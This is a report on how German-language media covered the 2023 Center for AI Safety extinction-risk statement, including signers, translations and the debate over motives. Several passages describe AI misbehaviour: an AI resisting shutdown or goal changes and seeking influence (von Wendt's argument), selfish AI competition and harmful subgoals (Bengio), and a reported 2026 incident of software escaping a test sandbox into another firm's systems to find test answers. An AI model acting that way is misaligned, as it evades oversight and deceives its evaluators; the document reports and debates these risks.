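# German-language press coverage of the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, May to June 2023

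## The one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred scientists, executives and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. News outlets in many countries, including Germany, Switzerland and Austria, reported on the statement. Critics responded that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

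### The wording and its purpose

The statement has 22 words in English. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a global priority, next to other "societal-scale risks", of which it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

The comparison concerns priority, meaning how much effort the world should spend. The sentence does not state the size of the danger or how likely it is compared with nuclear war. CAIS was less careful in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence also does not specify whose extinction its signers have in mind, but CAIS director Dan Hendrycks did so in an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC. According to ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he wrote that AI poses serious risks of human extinction and that the public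 deserves to know the stakes.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) placed a short preamble above the sentence, preserved in a copy of the *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023. CAIS wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were discussing a wide range of urgent AI risks, but that people still found it difficult to voice concern about some of the most severe. CAIS wanted to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern.

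In game theory, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. A researcher who worries about extinction, and who expects colleagues to laugh, has a reason to keep quiet even if half of those colleagues secretly worry too. A public list of respected names weakens that reason for all of them at once. Hendrycks described the aim similarly in Roose's New York Times article, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and said that even people within the field wrongly believed that just a handful of "doomers" existed.

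### Extinction, existential risk and present harms

The debate over the statement turns on three terms that journalists and experts often run together.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have lost control of their affairs. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and exploitative labour.

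As worded, the CAIS statement is about extinction risk alone. Press reports used looser language from the first day. Roose opened with an "existential threat to humanity" and then quoted the statement, which does not contain the word "existential". The difference hardly mattered to most readers, but it matters for establishing exactly what signers endorsed. The line between present harms and existential risks is not perfectly sharp either. In the press release, Hendrycks counted malicious use, misinformation and "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, but permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

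### Who signed, and how

CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. From there it reached several major AI companies, where some employees also signed it. By the day of publication, the statement had more than 350 signers, according to Roose and to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Most news reports led with the first five signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google weeks earlier to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The other three were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their position was unusual for company heads, since they were warning about a technology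 they were racing to build.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. None of Meta's leaders signed either, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) pointed out in its press release. Signers further down the list included philosophers, physicists, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, a former president of Estonia, the musician Grimes, and a few professors at German universities, such as the computer scientist Frank Hutter in Freiburg. A week after the launch, CAIS wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that the signers came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia.

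CAIS confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact, and it continued to add names. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu appear near the top of the current list but not near the top of the copy from 31 May, so the current list does not reliably show what a journalist could see on the first day.

The list of signatories is good evidence that concern about extinction had reached the leading laboratories and top researchers, but much weaker evidence about the field as a whole. CAIS approached people it expected to be sympathetic, at least at the start, and nobody recorded how many declined. Only a survey with a known sample could show what share of AI researchers agreed. CAIS overstated its evidence when its press release said the coalition was "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many qualified people believe a claim,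 which is a reason to investigate it, but arguments are needed to establish it.

### Why the statement is so short

Hendrycks told several journalists that CAIS kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general worry about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers and about what to do. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

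Because it is only one sentence long, the statement contains very little detail. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), an English-language report by Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, pointed out that the statement did not specify what the risks were, how severe the signers thought they were, how they might be reduced or who should reduce them.

The most obvious is a mechanism. Nobody could learn from the sentence how AI might kill everyone. Some signers had explained their thinking elsewhere, and DW summarised an account by Bengio that CAIS had discussed shortly before the launch. Bengio expected AI systems to be able, before long, to pursue goals by acting in the real world. A system with far more than human intelligence might then pursue goals that conflict with human values, and he described four ways in which this could come about:

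- A malicious person instructs the system to do harm.
- Its designers specify a goal badly, and the system pursues what they wrote instead of what they meant.
- On the way to a legitimate goal, the system adopts subgoals of its own that help it succeed at too high a cost to people.
- Competition among AI systems favours those that act selfishly and secure their own survival, much as natural selection does among animals.

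Hendrycks also mentioned AI-designed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics in an email to CBS, according to Bova in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. The bioweapon scenario requires a human attacker but no superintelligence, whereas a badly specified goal could do damage without anyone intending harm. A person could find only one of these scenarios plausible and still sign the statement.

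The statement also gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two can both call reducing the risk a global priority, because even a small chance of extinction may justify a great deal of effort. A newspaper reader who saw their names side by side could not tell how likely each of them thought extinction was.

The statement gives no timeframe for the risk. The CAIS press release referred to "advanced, future AI systems", which could mean systems five or fifty years away.

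Finally, the statement contains no policy proposals. Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped it would inspire more thought about measures that could reduce the risks. The signers already favoured different measures. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading developers and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Bengio wanted to forbid AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals in the real world. A text that chose between these proposals would probably have lost one of the two men as a signer.

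The statement's brevity also left room for different readings. The security expert Bruce Schneier, one of the signers, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June that he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, a danger to take seriously without panic. The headlines surprised him, and he concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". One case is little evidence about the other signers, most of whom presumably meant what they signed, but it shows that a signature did not always indicate belief in extinction risk, even though extinction is the only danger the sentence names.

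### The pause letter

German-language readers had met a similar appeal two months earlier, when the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Unlike the CAIS statement, the letter made a demand, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly.

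The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) also set out what should happen during the pause. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. Governments would create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. The dangers listed in the letter ranged from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might one day "replace us", but it did not use the word "extinction".

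The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, one of Germany's main national dailies, covered the letter at length in *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen* ("Open letter from tech heavyweights"). It opened with the question about losing control of civilisation, translated the central demand, and named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and others among more than 1,000 signers. It also linked the story to Germany through the Heidelberg start-up Aleph Alpha, which was developing similar language models. Readers of the article would have known something about the argument and the people making it before the CAIS statement appeared.

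By 5 May the pause letter had 27,565 signatures, many times the number CAIS would have at its launch, but its organisers had more trouble with them. Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned publication, and pranksters added people who had never signed. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged the false entries and said it had since improved its checks. Because the letter made a concrete demand, the institute also had to answer specific objections, explaining what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant (it suggested a limit on the computation used in training) and why a pause would not let other countries catch up.

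Altman had raised a similar objection, complaining that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Two months later he signed a text with no call for a pause and no technical detail. Meyer found some irony in that, but it is what one would expect if the demand for a pause had been the obstacle. Bengio signed both documents, while Musk and Wozniak signed only the first. Brevity does not explain every new name, though. Hinton was still working for Google in March, and Meyer thought this was why he had held back.

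### The European setting

The CAIS statement appeared half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Union was working on its AI Act, the bloc's first general law on artificial intelligence. According to DW, CAIS timed the statement to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden, where AI regulation was on the agenda. On 11 May, two committees of the European Parliament had backed a draft position with special rules for general-purpose systems and for models like GPT, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

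The full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, fifteen days after the CAIS statement. K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reports that it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote gave the Parliament a mandate to negotiate the final text of the AI Act with the member states and the European Commission, but did not make it law. The best-known provisions dealt with present harms. IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI* reported on the day of the vote that the Parliament wanted to ban AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, and to make providers of systems like ChatGPT disclose when content was machine-generated.

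## How German, Swiss and Austrian outlets reported it

Journalists could get the CAIS statement from news agencies or directly from CAIS, and they used it in quite different ways. The five examples come from Der Spiegel, Germany's international broadcaster, a technology site, a political monthly and a graphics agency. None is Swiss or Austrian, and they don't show how the NZZ, Der Standard, ORF or Die Presse covered the story, or how tagesschau and Die Zeit did in Germany.

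### Four texts about the statement

DW's English-language report of 30 May credits the agencies AFP, AP and Reuters. A large part of it summarises Bengio's scenarios from a CAIS newsletter, and DW probably added this summary itself. DW mentions that LeCun had not signed, but gives no reason and quotes no critic.

DW connected the statement to European regulation, which none of the other three texts did. Besides the meeting in Sweden, it reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, would meet Altman in San Francisco the following month to discuss how OpenAI would implement the AI Act, which was due to come into force by 2026. DW also reported that Altman, despite calling for regulation, had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's plans and then softened the threat.

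European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" before the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

*Existential risk*, an article in the German technology publication The Decoder, appeared in its English edition on the day of the launch and stayed much closer to the press release. It repeated the overstated passage about a "historic coalition" but attributed the words to CAIS. It then gave a long list of signers, arranged by achievement: those who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, the scientists behind AlphaGo and the GPT models, and professors from Chinese universities.

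The Decoder then discussed missing names in a separate passage, mentioning LeCun and his employer Meta. It added that Meta had an open-source policy and had built the LLaMA language models. It also mentioned the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had recently argued in the US Senate for more AI regulation. His absence shows that a missing signature did not necessarily mean opposition to regulation. The article was also the only one of the four with a comment from someone in the German-speaking countries, Charlotte Siegmann of the think tank KIRA.

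The Berlin political monthly Blätter included *Wenn die KI weiter fortgeschritten ist, könnte sie katastrophale oder existenzielle Risiken mit sich bringen* (2023) in its collection of documents on current affairs. The entry links to an expert statement of 30 May but prints a different CAIS passage, in English. Most of that passage describes what AI can already do, such as perpetuating bias, powering autonomous weapons, spreading misinformation and conducting cyberattacks. Only the last sentence is about more advanced AI in the future, which "could eventually pose catastrophic or existential risks".

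Blätter took its German title from this last sentence but dropped the word "eventually", which makes the danger sound a little closer. The entry also gives room to present harms, which the CAIS statement does not mention. Someone who read only this page would have thought the experts were warning about both present harms and future danger, and would not have seen the word "extinction".

Graphic News' infographic *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) ("AI experts warn of the wiping out of humanity") is the least careful of the four. Its German introduction presents three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as the experts. It then reports that they fear AI will become as deadly as pandemics or nuclear weapons, whereas the CAIS statement compares only the priority these dangers deserve. The agency supplies other publishers, so German editors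 could buy the text, but this does not show whether any of them printed it.

It was also the only one of the four to quote a critic. According to Graphic News, LeCun had recently tweeted that AI researchers most commonly react to such "prophecies of doom" by "face palming". A tweet is no better evidence of what most researchers think than a list of signatures is.

| Text | Date and language | Genre | Critics | EU regulation | Term for the danger |
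|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 30 May, English | Agency material with additions | LeCun's absence mentioned, nobody quoted | Yes | "risk of extinction" |
| The Decoder | 30 May, English edition | News report based on the press release | Absence of LeCun, Meta and Marcus mentioned, nobody quoted | No | "existential risk" in the headline, "risk of extinction" in the quotation |
| Blätter | Document dated 30 May, German title with English text | Document listing | None | No | "katastrophale oder existenzielle Risiken" |
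| Graphic News | 31 May, German headline and introduction with English text | Infographic | LeCun quoted | No | "Auslöschung" |

### Der Spiegel and the dispute over balance

Der Spiegel, one of Germany's most widely quoted news outlets, not only reported LeCun's absence but presented it as a sign of disagreement among experts. A reader translated the paragraph into English for an online forum on AI risk. In this translation, Der Spiegel wrote that LeCun, the third Turing Award winner, had "not wanted to sign any of the appeals so far" and sometimes described the warnings as "AI doomism". The article linked to one of his Twitter threads. The paragraph started an argument, though it does not show what position the whole article took.

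The reader who translated the paragraph found the coverage as a whole very impressive, but complained that even when experts come close to a consensus, a news site may still add a paragraph that makes their opinions look completely unclear. Media critics call this false balance. The standard example is climate reporting, in which journalists for years set one sceptic against one climate scientist, leaving audiences thinking the field was evenly split.

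The complaint is weak in its comparison with climate science, which only works if AI experts were close to a consensus. Surveys of researchers and reviews of the published literature show a scientific consensus on climate change, but in May 2023 the only evidence of a consensus on the risk of extinction from AI was the list of signatories.

Others besides LeCun dissented. A week after the statement, DeepLearning.AI, a teaching company founded by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, published a letter titled *Existential Risk?* and subtitled "I Don't Get It!", which called for a conversation about "the realistic risks". Looking back in 2026, Bareis and colleagues still described the public controversy as divided and polarised. They are not neutral, since they want attention to move from worst cases to how AI is built into society, and they studied 81 academic papers rather than polling researchers.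 Still, their description is hard to reconcile with a settled expert view.

The reader's point about proportion is stronger. Der Spiegel named LeCun as an example, which implies that there were others, but the paragraph doesn't indicate whether half the field or only a handful of colleagues shared his view. No journalist could have given a reliable figure, but Der Spiegel would have been more careful to say so.

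There was also good reason to mention LeCun. News reports relied heavily on the authority of Hinton and Bengio, and readers who knew that the three had shared a prize would naturally wonder whether he had signed too. Some journalists got this wrong. The American business site Quartz, for example, listed him as a signer. Roose got it right in the New York Times, as did DW and The Decoder. LeCun did disagree, so leaving him out would not have made the coverage more accurate.

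More seriously, the paragraph gives LeCun's verdict without his reasons. The labels "AI doomism" and "face palming" don't help a reader decide whether LeCun or Hinton is more likely to be right. Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, offered slightly more in a March 2024 interview for the journal TATuP. Speaking with von Wendt, he summed up LeCun's position as the view that talk of uncontrollable AI was mostly wild speculation based on studies with doubtful methods. A reader could at least check that claim by looking at the studies.

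Karl von Wendt, the novelist Heil was interviewing, thought Germany was too sceptical. He said that existential risk from AI was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain, but that hardly anyone in Germany took it seriously. Heil agreed only in part. He replied that German institutions, including the national Ethics Council, had studied the risks of AI at length, but that the possibility of uncontrollable AI had received less attention. Neither man cited a survey or a count of articles, and von Wendt campaigns on the issue through his novels and a blog. Still, their exchange is some evidence that the German public had not simply accepted the warning.

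### Translating "extinction"

The English word "extinction" describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. A species can go extinct because a meteorite strikes, because its food disappears or because hunters kill the last animals. German translators have several nouns to choose from, and each adds something that the English word lacks:

- *Aussterben* means dying out. Biologists use it for species, so it is the closest literal match, but people also use it for dialects and crafts that fade away over generations. It can therefore make the process sound slow.
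- *Auslöschung* means wiping out or extinguishing. It comes from a transitive verb, the kind that needs someone or something to perform the action.
- *Vernichtung* means destruction or annihilation. It has the same grammar as *Auslöschung*, and for German readers it also recalls the *Vernichtungslager*, the Nazi extermination camps.

The choice of word matters because the CAIS statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction. *Auslöschung durch KI* ("wiping out by AI") can cover everything from a bioweapon attack to competition among AI systems, but it more readily suggests an AI that turns on humanity. The word does not strictly imply intent, since an earthquake can also wipe out a village. Only an experiment with German readers could show how much the word changes what they imagine.

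Graphic News translated "extinction" as *Auslöschung*. Blätter avoided translating the word by using a passage about "catastrophic or existential" risks, a wider category. The translated paragraph from Der Spiegel contains no term for extinction, and DW and The Decoder did not need to translate the word in their English texts.

The interview between Heil and von Wendt contains two further translations of "extinction". Von Wendt described the CAIS statement as a call to take "existential risks" as seriously as nuclear war or a pandemic, which again widens its meaning. Heil asked how one might prevent the *Untergang der Menschheit*, the downfall of humanity. *Untergang* literally means going under, like a ship. It doesn't imply an agent, and it sounds more sudden than *Aussterben*, so it may be the best fit for a sentence that leaves the cause open. However, a civilisation can undergo an *Untergang*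 while many of its people survive.

### The extinction warnings of September 2026

Three years later, the risk of extinction from AI returned to the German news. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Coxon's warning divided scientists and that the Pentagon rejected it.

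The Cologne tabloid Express covered the debate on 13 September with a report from the news agency dpa that Express staff had edited. By then, Coxon was no longer the focus. The main news in Express' *KI-Forscher über „Gefahr, dass KI die Menschheit töte“* (2026) is Amodei's proposal to slow AI development and so gain one to two years. He made the proposal after an incident in which OpenAI's software broke out of a secured test environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to its test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the entire internet.

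This article gave much more detail than the CAIS statement had. It described a real incident and a proposed response, and reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity in the coming decade at more than ten per cent.

Express quoted Amodei, Hubinger, Coxon, Altman and Musk, who all supported either the warning or the call to slow down. Musk, whom the article described as a long-standing critic of Amodei, wrote that "Dario is right". Express gave critics less space and only summarised their views. It reported that parts of the AI industry had sharply criticised Amodei's earlier warnings, and that supporters of rapid development, some of them in Donald Trump's White House, pointed to the race with China. The article quoted no German-speaking expert and did not discuss EU regulation. Because dpa supplied the text, the choice of people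 quoted is weak evidence of the paper's own editorial position.

The objection had also changed. In 2023 LeCun disputed that the danger was real. The argument about China opposes slowing down, and someone who fully accepts Hubinger's estimate could still make it. This article therefore gave German readers a reason not to act on the warning, but no argument that the warning was wrong.

The headlines of September 2026 were also more direct about what would do the killing. On 9 September, Euronews' *„Spiel mit unserem Leben“* (2026) ("A gamble with our lives") still used the broad term *KI-Katastrophe*. Three days later, Markus Brauer asked in Schwarzwälder Bote's *Düstere Warnungen* (2026) ("Gloomy warnings") whether AI could wipe out humanity, "and if so, when and how". AI is the subject of his verb *auslöschen*, which makes explicit the agent that the noun *Auslöschung* only implies. AI is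 also the subject of "kill" in the Express headline, but the form *töte* is a subjunctive that German journalists use for reported speech, and it attributes the claim to Hubinger rather than the newspaper.

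## Signatories from the German-speaking countries and the dispute over motives

At least seven people working in Germany or Austria had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement by 31 May 2023, the day after its launch, according to the Wayback Machine's copy of the list from that day. The list included nobody at a Swiss institution. Four of the seven were listed under "AI Scientists" and three under "Other Notable Figures".

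| Name, in list order | Position | CAIS category |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Kane | Vice president of the International Institute for Peace in Vienna; previously the UN's top disarmament official | Other notable figure |
| Frank Hutter | Professor of machine learning, University of Freiburg | AI scientist |
| Huw Price | Emeritus professor, University of Bonn | Other notable figure |
| Ronald Freytag | Professor of psychology, Berlin | Other notable figure |
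| Joachim Weickert | Professor of mathematics and computer science, Saarland University | AI scientist |
| Ansgar Steland | Professor of stochastics, RWTH Aachen | AI scientist |
| Holger Hoos | Humboldt Professor of AI, RWTH Aachen and Leiden | AI scientist |

CAIS listed the signatories' workplaces but not their nationalities. German speakers who had moved abroad therefore appear under their foreign employers, and a German-sounding name is only a hint that a signatory belongs to this group. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, and Christoph Weniger, a physicist in Amsterdam, may belong to it, but the list does not show whether they do.

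By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety had added the computer scientists Sven Behnke in Bonn, Hector Geffner in Aachen, André Platzer in Karlsruhe, Stefan Tai in Berlin and Abhinav Valada in Freiburg to the list of signatories. It had also added Christoph Lampert of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, Wolfgang Slany of Graz University of Technology, and Tanja Messerli Ludi, who directs the Swiss publishers' and booksellers' association. Two less expected additions were Torsten Reil, who is co-head of Helsing, a German company that develops AI for the military, and Brent Goff, who was chief news anchor at DW. Goff's name is not on the 31 May copy of the list, so there is no sign that his signature affected DW's article of 30 May.

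Many well-known researchers appear in neither version, among them Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt. Their absence does not mean that they refused to sign, since CAIS may never have asked them.

The press gave the local signers little coverage. DW and The Decoder named none of the seven. TNW's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) didn't name them either. It reported that a sizeable proportion of the signatories came from Europe, but highlighted Hassabis, Hinton and the former Estonian president. Kane was 17th on the list, Hutter was 63rd and Hoos was near the end, so a reporter who copied the top names would have missed nearly all of the seven. A local paper in Freiburg or Aachen may have given them more coverage, but these three articles presented the statement as a warning from abroad, largely from company heads.

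### The case for the warning

Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of the think tank KIRA, is not on the 31 May list, but she defended the statement on the day it came out. She told The Decoder that talk of AI ending humanity "can feel like science fiction", but gave as reasons for concern abuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling present and future systems. All but the last are failings of the people who build or use AI, so someone could accept most of her list without believing that AI would turn on humanity.

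Hutter had spoken to journalists about the subject before CAIS published its statement. His profile page at Science Media Center Germany, an organisation that puts reporters in touch with scientists, lists a statement he gave on 3 April 2023 about the risks of current AI research. In October 2023 he co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper led by Bengio. This was a stronger commitment than signing one sentence, since a paper has to give reasons. In his interview with Heil, the novelist von Wendt called the paper an appeal similar to the CAIS statement and pointed out that the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman had put his name to it.

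Hoos signed both the pause letter and the CAIS statement. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, an interview about the pause letter, he said that the six-month pause should be used to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. He also objected to a few profit-driven American corporations controlling a key technology, and wanted the EU to build a public AI centre for about ten billion euros.

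Hoos went much further at a press briefing on 1 December 2023, where he said that research aimed at creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be banned. By AGI he meant AI that equals or surpasses humans across the whole range of intellectual abilities. He proposed treating such research as Germany treats human cloning, for which a scientist could get neither public funding nor a job. Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz* (2023) ("Is AI on the way to superintelligence?") records the briefing in full.

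He argued that society was not ready to handle AGI responsibly, however near it was. At the time he thought it was a long way off, partly because ChatGPT could reason logically only to a very limited extent. He argued that inequality would grow if machines could do every job in a factory, and that people who draw purpose from their work would lose that purpose. He also saw no technical reason why progress should stop once AI had reached the human level. Beyond that point he would worry a great deal about losing control, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around its built-in safeguards. He compared the problem to asteroids, saying it would be foolish to start taking them seriously only after finding one that will hit in three years.

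Hoos nevertheless added that AGI risks must not dominate public debate, and that the damage people can do with existing AI was much more urgent. He was especially worried about manipulation in the elections of 2024. This view is compatible with the CAIS statement he signed, which calls the risk of extinction a global priority but does not call it the most urgent problem in AI. RWTH Aachen lists two later television contributions by him to programmes on AI out of control, for ORF and 3sat in March 2026 and for the German magazine programme *Frontal* in September 2026.

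Von Wendt gave a more theoretical argument. He wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels as Karl Olsberg. In the interview, he and Heil discussed why anyone should worry about a loss of control that was still speculative, and von Wendt began with the problem of hiring a builder. The client may fail to explain what he wants, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and the client may be unable to check the work, since some defects show only after years. Economists call the study of such cases principal-agent theory. Von Wendt thought all three difficulties were worse with AI, because we understand AI systems far less well than we understand people and cannot take them to court.

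Von Wendt then turned to AI systems that make plans. If such a system's model of the world includes itself, almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. It has the same reason to resist changes to its goal and to try to gain influence. Researchers call these aims instrumental goals because they help achieve nearly any other goal. Von Wendt conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini, the leading models of the time, were not yet agents of this kind, but he feared that the critical phase could begin before 2030. He did not want to stop AI altogether. In his view, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could solve most scientific problems without this danger.

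The argument explains why a capable planner might come into conflict with the people who run it. To conclude that it would destroy humanity, one must also assume that the system would win the conflict and that nobody would notice the problem in time. Von Wendt thought superior intelligence and a talent for manipulation made this likely. Jessica Heesen, who works on the ethics of AI in Tübingen, called such scenarios completely unrealistic at the briefing in December 2023 and said she could not see how they were supposed to work. Her example was an AI that is told to find a remedy for lung cancer and kills everyone, since without people there is no lung cancer. She objected that the steps between the wrong goal and everyone's death were missing, and von Wendt's builder example does not provide them.

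### Did Germany take the risk seriously?

Later events lend some support to von Wendt's complaint that hardly anyone in Germany took such risks seriously. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"), wrote that more and more countries had founded AI safety institutes, while Germany and Italy were left out of the international network. Both authors work for KIRA, which campaigns for more attention to AI risks, but the absence of a German institute is easy to check.

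In July 2026 the industry association Bitkom published *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* ("Make AGI preparedness a national priority"). Bitkom considered AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and judged Germany insufficiently prepared. This assessment supports the complaint about the past, but its publication also shows that the subject had by then reached the mainstream of German business. Bitkom addressed a broader set of consequences than von Wendt, covering the economy, society and security.

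German academics have also studied the question. *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a research project page from ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute where Heil works, lists publications and talks from 2023 to 2025. Some of them focus on explaining the fear itself. One conference talk in 2025 examined the "tacit assumptions" and rhetoric behind stories of existential risk. Von Wendt could fairly reply that studying why people are afraid is different from studying whether they are right.

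### The motive objection

From the first day, some people suspected that company leaders had signed for business reasons. TNW remarked that cynics might notice how many of those warning about AI also resisted rules that could hurt their companies. Some German coverage made this suspicion easier to hold by presenting Altman as the leader of the effort, although he had only signed a text that CAIS wrote. Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post from Germany's largest research organisation, described the signers as a group of well-known people "led by Sam Altman" who had made their demand in a "media-effective manner".

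The strongest form of the objection combines three claims about the executives. One is that the warning works as advertising. A company that says its product might one day end humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. Heesen made a related point about OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI act on human values. She said OpenAI imagines a malicious superintelligence and then conveniently supplies the tools for dealing with it, which she called a great marketing gag. She was speaking about OpenAI's research programme, not the CAIS statement, but the same reasoning applies to both.

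Another claim is that the warning gives AI companies influence over the rules. Lawmakers who believe that AI could kill everyone will want advice from people who understand the most powerful systems, and many of those people work for the companies. Rules written to prevent future catastrophes may also not restrict today's products, while licences for large models could keep smaller competitors out. Altman's behaviour that spring fits this claim. He threatened to leave Europe only a week before the statement, according to SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity, risk should be ‘global priority’*, and he was due to meet von der Leyen in the same week as the statement. This shows that he had an interest in shaping the rules and an opportunity to do so, but not that he signed for that reason.

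The last claim is that the executives' conduct shows they are not sincere. According to The European Conservative's *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against “Risk of Extinction From AI”*, the German technology writer Jürgen Geuter wrote on Twitter that if the signers were serious, "they wouldn't keep building these systems and selling them". Kersting similarly remarked that Musk had asked for a six-month pause and had his own AI system when the six months were over.

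Von Wendt accepted much of this. In the interview, he and Heil also discussed the commentator Sascha Lobo's warning that AI companies had an interest in steering attention to speculative future risks. Von Wendt said he understood why people distrusted Musk or Altman, since they might be speaking from business calculation or self-importance and were doing everything to bring the danger about. But Hinton, Bengio and many other scientists had signed too, and he thought it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots". He would rather the public argued about the evidence than speculated about motives.

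### What a motive changes

AI could cause human extinction or not regardless of whether Altman profits from saying so, but a profit motive can make his signature weaker evidence of what he believes. Suppose that 80 per cent of executives who believe in the danger would sign such a statement, but only 10 per cent of those who do not. Believers are then eight times as likely to sign as non-believers, so a signature is strong evidence of belief. Now suppose that the business advantages raise the share of non-believers who would sign to 60 per cent. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and a signature is almost no evidence of belief. These percentages are invented, but in general, the more reason people have to sign regardless of what they believe, the weaker the evidence their signatures provide.

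Geuter's inference is weaker than it looks, because an executive can believe that the systems are dangerous and still build them, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Von Wendt described the companies as racing across a minefield. This excuse is convenient because it permits what the executive already wanted to do, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is sincere. Actions against a company's own interests would be better evidence. Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development goes further than a signature, although a slowdown that binds everyone would also hold back his competitors.

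Von Wendt's reply is a good answer to the charge of insincerity. Judging by their stated affiliations, twelve of the first twenty people on the list of 31 May did not work for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. None of the seven signers in Germany and Austria named a company as their employer. They included a professor of stochastics in Aachen and a retired UN official in Vienna, who had nothing obvious to gain from making ChatGPT sound powerful.

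Academics have interests too. Hoos wanted billions of euros for public AI research, and warnings about what American companies might build in secret help to make that case. But his interest conflicted with OpenAI's. He both distrusted the company's publicity and feared the technology. At the December briefing he dismissed Q*, a rumoured OpenAI breakthrough, as "Marketing Hot Air", and also called for a ban on research aimed at AGI.

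The reply does not fully answer Lobo, however, because his charge is that sincere scientists act as "useful idiots" by lending their credibility to a message that serves the companies. Answering him would require finding out whether the message did serve the companies, for instance by weakening the rules on their existing products.

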